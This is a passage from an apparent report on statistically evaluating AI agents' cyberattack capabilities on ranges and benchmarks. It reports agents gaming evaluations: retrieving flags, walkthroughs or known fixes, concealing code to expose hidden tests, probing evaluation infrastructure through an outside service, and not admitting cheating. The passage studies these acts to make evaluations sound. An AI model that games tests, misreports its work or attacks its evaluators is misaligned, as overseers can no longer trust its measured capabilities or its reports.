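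Multiplying milestone pass rates can improve the estimate of full-chain success if extra attempts are started at the later milestones, which few ordinary runs reach. With ordinary complete runs alone, the product equals the observed success rate and adds no information. For example, if 20 of 40 runs pass the first milestone, 5 of those pass the second and 1 of those finishes, the product is (20/40) × (5/20) × (1/5) = 1/40.

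In the next example, a tester makes 40 attempts at each of four milestones, starting each attempt with the earlier milestones already complete.

| Milestone | Passed | Rate p | (1 − p)/(40p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 of 40 | 0.8 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 20 of 40 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 12 of 40 | 0.3 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 8 of 40 | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| Full chain | | 0.024 | 0.190 |

The last column shows each rate's squared relative error. If all the attempts are independent, these squared errors approximately add up, so the relative error of the product is √0.190, or 44%. Calculated on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the lower limit above zero, the 95% interval for the full chain's success rate is about 1.0% to 5.6%. The tester would need about 215 complete runs to get the same standard error by counting full successes.

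More than half of the uncertainty comes from the fourth milestone, so further attempts are most useful there. But the hardest part of a chain can differ between models. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two Gemini models on a small security task in which the agent had to find a generated value, carry out eight other actions and then reuse the value. Among runs in which the model found the value, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 205 of 210, while Gemini 3.7 Flash finished only 90 of 249. The older model mostly failed before finding the value and the newer one mostly failed afterwards, so a tester who allocated attempts using the older model's results would have focused on the wrong part of the task for the newer one.

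### The milestone method

The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) applied this approach to AI agents. If no complete run succeeded, the researchers started the agent at each milestone from a state prepared with a human-written solution to the earlier steps. They then combined the pass rates using a Bayesian version of the product above.

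Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) proved in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that, with N attempts at each milestone, the product of the milestone success rates never has a larger variance than the success rate from N complete runs. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the exact formula gives the same result. A longer account of the project, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, gives an example with two milestones that the agent passes 1 time in 20 each. The full chain then succeeds 1 time in 400, and 100 attempts at each milestone give a variance 9.5 times lower than 100 complete runs.

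That comparison assumes that the two designs use about the same resources. If a run stops as soon as the agent fails, most complete runs end at the first milestone and use half as much, which reduces the advantage to about five times. On a cyber range, the original comparison is probably more accurate, because a stuck agent usually keeps trying until its budget runs out.

Lower variance doesn't help if the estimate is wrong on average. Højmark and colleagues tested ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone. When they counted a complete run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the milestone interval contained the measured success rate on nine of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, the interval was entirely below the measured rate on seven tasks. In a scavenger hunt through folders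 of puzzles, for example, the agent reached the right final answer in 79% of runs, but the milestone estimate was 39%.

Two of the seven misses are small enough to be chance, since 100 complete runs also give an imprecise rate. The other five are harder to attribute to chance. They matter for dangerous capabilities because they make the agent look safer than it is, even on tasks that Højmark and colleagues chose for their strict order.

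### Help from an expert

For milestones that the agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. At each step, the model wrote several possible next messages, which the testers sorted from most to least probable. A human expert then chose the first one that seemed to make progress. Choosing the message in position i counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which gives an estimated success probability of

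P = Π 1/(i_j(i_j + 1))

where i_j is the position chosen at step j. If the expert takes the first message three times and the second message once, the estimate is ½ × ½ × ½ × ⅙ = 1/48.

The formula penalizes help even when the agent needs none. Choosing the first message halves the estimate, although any of the messages might have worked. One task asked the agent to submit 1 and keep doubling it through eight milestones. The agent succeeded in 96% of complete runs, but the expert method gave 0.4%, because eight first choices give (½)^8 = 0.0039. With one first choice per step, an intrusion with 500 easy steps would get an estimate of about 10^−151.

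Højmark and colleagues compare the method with *importance sampling*, in which a tester samples from a distribution where successes are more common and then corrects for the difference. The correct weight for a sequence x is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the agent alone and q(x) is its probability with the expert choosing. The method instead uses 1/(i(i + 1)), a fixed guess that ignores both probabilities. On the ten tasks, its estimates were always too low and had little relation to the measured rates.

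The longer account proposes a replacement called the *Expert Completion Ratio*. At each step, an expert counts how many of the sampled messages would make progress, for example 3 of 10, and continues with the best one. Multiplying these shares gives the estimate. The estimates were much closer on several tasks, with 98% for the doubling task, but each figure averages only three runs. The method also assumes that an agent never recovers from a poor message, and it still requires an expert to read every alternative at every step, which is impractical for an intrusion lasting many hours.

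Expert help may also make an agent perform worse. Shao and colleagues gave both Gemini models a hint about which services used the web protocol HTTP and which used the remote-login protocol SSH. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 95% of runs with the hint, compared with 66% with a neutral message of the same length. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint lowered the success rate from 99% to 79%. The tasks were short and ran in containers, but the results show that testers cannot simply assume help improves an agent's performance and subtract the gain afterwards.

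### Splitting

*Splitting* also estimates the chain one milestone at a time, but starts from states that the agent reached itself. Kahn and Harris used the idea in 1951 to estimate particle transmission. On a range it works as follows:

1. Start a group of runs and stop each one when it passes the first milestone or exhausts the budget for that stage.
2. Save the full state of every run that passed, as for any fork.
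3. Launch several continuations from each saved state and stop them at the next milestone.
4. Repeat until the final goal, then multiply the observed pass rates.

If 8 of 40 runs pass the first milestone, continuing each of those 8 five times gives 40 new attempts. If 8 of these pass the second milestone, and 4 of the 40 continuations from there reach the final goal, the estimated success rate for the full chain is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4%. If the true rate is 0.4%, there is an 85% chance that 40 ordinary runs would produce no successes.

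Each success should be continued enough times to roughly replace the runs that failed. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) credits Glasserman and colleagues with the advice to keep the expected number of active runs stable from one level to the next. With a pass rate of 20%, ten continuations per success would double the number of attempts at every milestone, while two would soon leave none.

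Splitting is most useful when full success is rare and the difficulty is spread over several milestones. The table shows how much testing is needed to reduce the standard error to a quarter of the true rate. It assumes four equally hard milestones, each using a quarter of the resources of a complete run, with independent continuations and no resources needed for saving or restoring.

| True full-chain rate | Complete runs without splitting | Equivalent cost with splitting |
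|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38 | 23 |
| 5% | 304 | 72 |
| 1% | 1,584 | 139 |
| 0.1% | 15,984 | 296 |

In practice, continuations of the same run are not independent, because they share its earlier choices and its build. In the earlier forking example, the design effect is about 6, so the 40 continuations give roughly as much information as 7 independent ones. If the last three milestones in the table had the same design effect, splitting would take more effort than ordinary runs at a true rate of 5% (about 340 against 304) but still far less at 1% (about 660 against 1,584). Saving states from many parent runs and launching fewer continuations from each reduces the design effect.

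For an agent like Claude Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, ordinary repetition is the better choice. In theory it takes little more effort, and it requires no assumptions about milestones or snapshots.

Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators draw on the literature about rare events, and several groups have since applied such methods to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets the levels during the test instead of in advance. The method repeatedly drops the runs that have made the least progress and replaces them with copies of better ones, as *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) explains for financial simulations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation, a closely related method, to estimate how often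 responses exceed a given severity. A model's response takes seconds to produce and needs no network, so neither language-model study shows that splitting works on a range with many machines. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) forks agents from saved sandboxes, but does so to train them.

### What forty failures can support

Sometimes the agent fails every attempt at every milestone, a record that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls a clean sheet. The paper examines what a clean sheet implies about a *campaign*, in which an attacker may try many times. The paper's answer depends on what the attacker loses after a failure. Under *full reset*, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under *full retention*, the agent keeps all the milestones it has passed and loses only the attempt.

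Their main example uses old results from Phuong and colleagues. On a task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed ten unguided attempts at all four milestones. If the true pass rates are p₁ to p₄, the probability of forty failures is

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10

At 97.5% confidence, the tester rules out every combination of rates that makes this probability less than 2.5%. Among the remaining combinations, p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four rates equal 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%. At those rates, one uninterrupted pass through the chain succeeds with probability 0.088^4, about 0.006%.

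Calculating a separate upper limit for each milestone would be much less informative. Ten failures in ten attempts give a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 30.8%, and multiplying four such limits gives 0.9%, about 150 times the joint limit. The four success rates are very unlikely to all be at their upper limits, because forty failures in forty attempts would then have a probability of only 4 in 10 million.

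Let B be the number of attempts in the campaign, where each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. Under full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row. That sequence can start at any of B − 3 positions, so

P(full chain within B attempts) ≤ (B − 3) × p₁p₂p₃p₄

The risk stays at or below 1% if B is at most 169. The bound is slightly too cautious because a new sequence can start only after the previous one has failed. A computer-assisted calculation that accounts for this raises the limit to 185.

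Under full retention, the four successes needn't be consecutive. With pass rates of 8.8%, the probability of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same forty failures therefore support the 1% claim for at most ten attempts.

| After a failure, the agent | Largest campaign with a risk of at most 1% | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starts again from the beginning | 169 attempts | Analytic bound |
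| Starts again from the beginning | 185 attempts | Computer-assisted proof |
| Keeps the first two milestones once it has passed both | 20 attempts | Analytic bound |
| Keeps every milestone | 10 attempts | Exact calculation |

The third row applies the general bound of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues to a case they don't work out for this record. In that case, a single lasting foothold halfway through the chain removes most of the advantage of full reset.

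Full retention is often the more realistic rule for an intrusion. An agent that controls a server can usually try several exploits against the next machine without losing the server, and a stolen password keeps working until someone changes it. A single run on "The Last Ones" can contain many attempts at the same milestone. Full reset fits a defended network where defenders respond to every mistake by removing the intruder and repairing the damage. To support the 1% claim for 100 attempts, a tester would need 9 failures per milestone under full reset but 111 under full retention.

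The tester must fix the number of attempts in advance, and the rule gives no guarantee if any attempt succeeds. It covers only attackers whose chance of reaching each milestone never exceeds the tested rate, regardless of what happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between tested and real success rates the *transport assumption*, and the forty attempts do not test it.

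### Prepared states and other routes

A prepared state can be easier or harder than one the agent reaches itself. It may contain a tidy list of passwords and no locked accounts, or it may lack a detail the agent would have noticed on the way. In one of the ten tasks Højmark and colleagues studied, the agent had to modify a program, run it and modify it again. The milestone estimate was 0.1% when the second stage continued from the agent's own work and 4.3% when it started from a human solution.

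The measured rate of 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.03% to 5.4%, so it can't show which estimate was closer to the true rate. The longer account concludes that the second estimate was too high only by taking 1% as the true rate. The lower estimate also depended on only seven successful first stages, all of poor quality, which the testers reused for 100 continuations. Treating those continuations as independent made that estimate's interval too narrow.

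On a range, the tester can check for this bias at any milestone the agent sometimes reaches unaided, by comparing the agent's pass rate from prepared states with its pass rate from states it reached itself. The check is impossible at milestones the agent never reaches unaided, which is where the tester most needs prepared states.

Alternative routes cause the underestimates that appeared when Højmark and colleagues graded only the final answer. The longer account lists several ways in which this happens:

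- The agent completes milestones in a different order. In one task from Phuong and colleagues, it could have installed a piece of software before signing up for a service, but the milestones required the reverse.
- It gets past a milestone by luck. One step had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess correctly 1 time in 12.
- It uses a method the testers did not expect, such as calculating in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour.
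- It passes the milestone without showing it in a form the grader recognizes.

The router fault on "Zero Energy", which let agents bypass the outward-facing machines, had the same effect as the first three. A tester who had made those machines a compulsory milestone would have counted successful intrusions as failures. A milestone is safest when no route can avoid it. Creating a Bitcoin wallet is a good example, since it is hard to generate an address without one. For a network takeover, controlling the domain controller is probably a better milestone than using a particular exploit to get there. Successful complete runs can serve as a check, because a success that skips a milestone shows that the product leaves out a route.

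### When steps succeed together

The product formula is exact only if each rate comes from runs that have passed the earlier milestones. Tests that start each milestone from a prepared state can miss a condition that affects several milestones at once, such as an administrator password that works on every machine in some builds.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones, two attempts and full retention. A hidden condition holds in a fraction r of campaigns. Every attempt succeeds when it holds and fails otherwise. A tester who starts each attempt in a fresh campaign measures a success rate of r at each milestone and multiplies the two rates to get r². But the agent completes both milestones whenever the condition holds, so the true probability is r. With r = 0.1, the tester reports a risk of 1% when the true risk is 10%.

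The error also occurs under less extreme conditions, and it grows with the number of milestones. If an agent passes each of four milestones with probability 0.9 on one build in ten and 0.1 on the rest, its average pass rate is 0.18 at every milestone. Multiplying those averages gives an estimate of 0.18^4 = 0.1% for the full chain. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.9^4 + 0.9 × 0.1^4 = 6.6%, more than 60 times higher.

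Hidden conditions also weaken the conclusion from forty failures. Without any assumption about how the milestones relate, the tester knows only that the whole chain can't be more likely than its hardest step. If all forty attempts used separate builds, the upper limit on the chance of completing the chain in one attempt is 8.8%, compared with 0.006% when the tester can multiply the step probabilities. If all forty used one build, the record could be even more misleading. For example, if one build in ten is completely open and the rest are completely secure, the tester sees forty failures 90% of the time.

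Dependence can also make the product too high. If half of all builds block the first milestone and the other half block the second, the tester measures a 50% success rate at each and reports 25%, but the agent never completes the chain.

To account for differences between builds, the tester can make attempts at every milestone on each build, multiply the success rates within each build, and average the products across builds. In the example with four milestones, this gives 6.6% if the rates are accurate. Splitting also accounts for these differences, because every continuation from a saved state runs on the same build. Both methods still need enough builds to include the favourable ones. If one build in ten is favourable, a trial on ten randomly chosen builds has a 35% chance of including none.

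## When a single successful compromise counts as evidence

One full-chain success can support the *existence claim* that this agent took over this network at least once. It is much weaker evidence for a *rate claim* about how often the agent succeeds, or a *transfer claim* about whether it would succeed on other networks.

Suppose an agent takes over a network in one of ten runs. If the success is genuine, it shows that the agent can compromise the network, and later failures don't change that. But the success rate remains almost unknown, because the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. An attacker would need about 400 attempts per success at the bottom of that range and two or three at the top.

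A single compromise is even weaker evidence that the agent can take over other networks. If the evaluators had drawn the test network at random from all small corporate networks, one takeover would show only that the agent can take over at least 2.5% of them, at 97.5% confidence. Taking over two out of two randomly drawn networks would raise that lower limit to 15.8%. Evaluators design their ranges rather than drawing them at random, so even these limits may not hold. A claim about other networks therefore depends mainly on a judgement about how closely the range resembles them.

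### Verifying a success

A program usually checks whether a run succeeded, often by looking for a *flag*, a secret string stored at the goal. An agent can sometimes get the flag without carrying out the attack. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, found that GPT-5 and o3 had solved a few tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, by looking up flags or walkthroughs on the web. In another case, agents found a solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

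An evaluator can check a reported success in five steps:

1. Read the trace (the full record of commands and outputs) and note how the agent gained each machine and password.
2. Confirm the final state of the network through a connection the agent could not reach.
3. Look for leaked answers and unintended routes.
4. Replay the agent's commands on a fresh build.
5. Rerun the agent a fixed number of times.

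The agent's own account can't replace the trace. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Runs of many hours take a long time to read, so CAISI uses language models to find suspicious passages, which people then check. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, review became significantly more reliable once reviewers had the intended solution to compare with the trace. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. To its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat, though its reviewers could have missed some.

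For the second step, a new random flag in every run stops an agent from getting credit for a string it found online or in the remains of an earlier run. The evaluator should also check that the damage is in the target. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that writes a faulty test program, sees it crash and reports a flaw in the target. A grader that checks only for a crash would accept this report. On a range, the domain controller's own logs should show the new administrator account and the time it first logged in.

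Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend *canaries*, random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one turns up in the agent's output, the evaluator should not trust the score. Finding none proves less, because the agent may have found a leak that had no canary. They suggest paying for an agent whose only job is to cheat, with a budget of, say, $10,000. If it can't break the test for that sum, a success that cost much less is more likely to be real.

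Unintended routes are harder to judge than leaks. In one CAISI test, GPT-4o had to use a specific software flaw to send a server into an endless loop. The model instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The attack worked, but it gave no evidence that the model could exploit the flaw. CAISI has since told agents that it will score such attempts as failures.

If an agent enters a range through an unplanned weakness, as with the router fault on "Zero Energy", it has still taken over the network, but it hasn't shown that it could beat the defences it bypassed. Attacking the computer that hosts the range is different, because the agent then gets the flag without taking over the target. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that cheating and competence draw on the same ability in security tests, so an attack on the host may take more skill than the intended solution.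 The evaluator should report host attacks separately.

One such case occurred in an AISI evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

The replay in step four uses the script described earlier for measuring environment noise, but here it tests whether the route works on a network that no previous agent has touched. That rules out leftover progress of the kind Sperisen and colleagues saw. A failed replay doesn't refute the original success, because some exploits depend on precise timing. An exploit that works a fifth of the time will fail three replays in a row 51% of the time.

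For a rate claim, only the reruns in step five count, as after any search that stops at its first success.

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The network's logs do not confirm the takeover | No success, and the grader may have been wrong in other runs too |
| The agent found a leaked answer | The run shows neither ability nor inability |
| The agent attacked the host or the grader | No success on the range, but a separate finding about the agent |
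| The agent used an unplanned weakness in the target | A real takeover, but no evidence about the defences it bypassed |
| Replays fail on every fresh build | The success may depend on a fault or leftover in the original build |
| Replays work but reruns of the agent fail | The existence claim holds, and the rate may be low |
| Replays and reruns both succeed | The existence claim holds, and the reruns give an estimate of the rate |

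### How false successes accumulate

A small fault in the range can make a false success likely in a long trial. Suppose a fault lets the agent through in 2% of runs, whatever it does. In 50 independent runs, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64

Trying many configurations has the same effect. An evaluator who tests every combination of five models, five prompts and two scaffolds once also makes 50 runs and has the same 64% chance of a false success. If the report describes only the combination that worked, readers will see one success in one run.

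Whether to believe a success also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Suppose the evaluator thought there was a 10% chance that the agent could complete the attack, and that a capable agent would do so in 20% of runs. A single run then has a 2% chance of a genuine success, about the same as the chance of a false one. If verification removes nine in ten false successes and keeps all the genuine ones, a success that passes has about a 91% chance of being genuine.

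Running more trials does not replace verification. The 64% figure assumes that the fault occurs independently in each run. If one build in 50 has a fault that lets every run succeed and the rest have none, an evaluator who makes all 50 runs on one build will usually see no false successes, but has a 2% chance of seeing 50. Rerunning the agent on the faulty build would only produce more false successes.

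Searching through prompts and scaffolds is legitimate when the aim is to find out what a model can do, and a verified success counts however long the search took. But the search distorts the measured success rate. Suppose 20 scaffolds each have a true success rate of 10% and get ten runs. The chance that at least one succeeds three or more times is 77%, so the best scaffold's measured rate will probably be at least three times its true rate. The evaluator should report how many configurations the search covered and estimate the best one's success rate from new runs.

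### Two cases where the scoring changed the result

The best-documented disputes over doubtful successes concern software tasks, not cyber ranges. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, known as its 50% time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

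| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Each depends on a different assumption about the cheating runs. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes the shortcut was as good as a solution. Discarding them assumes they were otherwise like the rest, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

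METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 software tasks, by Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool. A language model read all 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The agent usually found the fix on the public web and sometimes in the project's version history. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

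The fall is much smaller than one might expect from the 63% figure. Opus 4.8 had looked up the answers to about 400 of the tasks it solved. With the answers out of reach, it still solved about 534 of the 731 tasks. At most 330 of those were tasks it had not looked up, so it could solve at least half of the tasks whose answers it had retrieved. A success that relied on a retrieved answer is no evidence that the agent could solve the task unaided, but it is also poor evidence that the agent could not.

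Restricting the internet may also have removed legitimate help. The study comes from a vendor, Cursor, which recommends its own private benchmark as an alternative. However, the largest drop was in Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, which fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, so the leak affected some models far more than others and distorted the comparison between them.

Some successes were still unsound after the leak was closed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. In 9.4% of tasks, the main problem human reviewers found was that the tests accept incomplete fixes. Other tasks have tests so strict that they reject correct solutions.

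### Does an attacker need more than one success?

Some researchers argue that one success is enough to treat a model as dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that this applies to hacking in particular, because attackers can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked and the possible profit justifies spending a lot on attempts. Attempts can also be very cheap. Sperisen and colleagues spent less than $20 on model use to solve every challenge in their test, although those challenges were much smaller than a full intrusion.

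The opposing argument is that a failed attempt not only uses computing time but can also lock an account, get the attacker's address blocked or alert the defenders. Wei and colleagues accept this for what they call *stateful* targets, which keep a memory of earlier attempts and can't be reset by the attacker. Their examples include penetration tests and attacks on networks. In their model, an attacker gets only one attempt at such a target, but can make many at a program on the attacker's own computer.

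Most real targets fall between unlimited attempts and a single one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the campaign with probability d, because the defenders notice or the attacker loses access. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)·d)

| Success rate per attempt | No failure ends the campaign | 10% of failures end it | 50% of failures end it | Every failure ends it |
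|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

If failed attempts have no consequences, an agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts is as dangerous as one that succeeds on 50%, except that it needs more time and money. If a tenth of failures end the campaign, the first agent has a 9% chance of eventually succeeding and the second has a 91% chance. The formula also assumes that p is the same on every attempt.

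One success is strong evidence of danger if the attacker can reset the target, or can choose among many similar targets and needs to compromise only one, no matter which. Reliability matters more if the attacker wants to compromise one particular organisation, has only one stolen password to start from, or must stay hidden. A success on the undefended ranges in AISI's April post gives an estimate of p but no information about d.

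Wei and colleagues describe how attackers can also rehearse by studying a target, building a copy and improving their agent on the copy before the real attempt. With at most eight hours on one high-end GPU, the researchers raised an open model's score on beginner hacking challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

An attacker with a good copy of the target network may not need a reliable agent. If the agent succeeds once in ten runs on the copy, and a script of its commands then works on 95% of fresh builds, the attacker can use the script on the real network. The replay rate then matters more than the agent's success rate. This works only if the copy closely matches the target, which is hard to achieve if the attacker has seen the network only from outside.

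### How developers and AISI treat a first success

Test reports often count a task as solved after one success. Wei and colleagues list the number of attempts used in several 2025 documents. OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini gave the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, while Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30. A model that solves a task 10% of the time would score 72% by OpenAI's measure and 96% by Anthropic's, so readers can't compare the two scores directly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* counts challenges solved "at least once" and credits the model with 7 of 11 long attack scenarios.

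Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a system for scoring the difficulty of attack scenarios, also gives a reason to take a single solved step seriously. A model that completes an expert-level step gives its operator expert-level capability. But the system scores stealth separately from the skill of breaking in, so a break-in that is easily detected earns little credit for stealth.

Decisions about safeguards seem to need more than one successful compromise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarized the results, that level involves three tests: professional hacking challenges, a test of whether the model exploits known flaws consistently, and a cyber range. GPT-5.3-Codex had a combined pass rate of 80% on the range, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.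 If this second-hand account is right, OpenAI tests for reliability, and one compromise would not be enough.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm by a particular path. The definition contains no success rate, so the importance of one compromise depends on the path. A single success matters more if the harm requires breaching any one of thousands of possible targets than if it requires breaching one well-guarded power company. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources an attack requires and how capable the attacker is. Developers could also state how many times the attacker can fail and still succeed.

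AISI drew a cautious conclusion when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the full attack chain in the range "The Last Ones". It wrote that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. This conclusion goes slightly beyond an existence claim because it generalizes from one range to a class of networks, though AISI limits that class to networks with the same weaknesses as the range. Digital Watch reports that when GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the range, AISI took this as a sign that the progress was not confined to one family of models.

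Some sceptics doubt that such results transfer to real networks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and that its release led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weak evidence about what GPT-5.5 can do. Safeguards may have stopped attackers from using its full ability, and smaller attacks would not count against the sceptics' argument.

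### What zero successes leave open

Ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%. A later model may also succeed where an earlier one failed, as Mythos Preview's newer checkpoint did on "Cooling Tower". Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of its long attack scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol later completed seven.

A change in how people use a model can also end a run of failures. In an earlier RAND study, people who had up to eight hours and the help of August 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder hacking challenges. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to newer Claude models in Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself. The agent solved each one in under an hour. Both the models and the set-up had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

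Some trials don't give the agent a fair chance to succeed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 test transcripts found problems including refusals and faulty tool use. A model that declines the task, or whose command line doesn't work, gets the same score as one that tries and fails. AISI's misconfigured evaluation was impossible to solve, so any model that attempted it honestly would have had zero successes.

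An evaluator should check a result of zero successes as carefully as a success. The most useful check is to run a known solution on the same build, because if that also fails, the agent's failures are not evidence about its ability. The evaluator should then read the transcripts for refusals, tool faults and runs that were still making progress when the budget ran out.

Scoring rules can also produce a zero. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated or tried to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's cyber tests. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in all ten runs and the evaluator marks every run as a failure, the agent scores 0 of 10, even though nobody has seen it try the intended attack. The evaluator has to close the shortcut and run the trial again.
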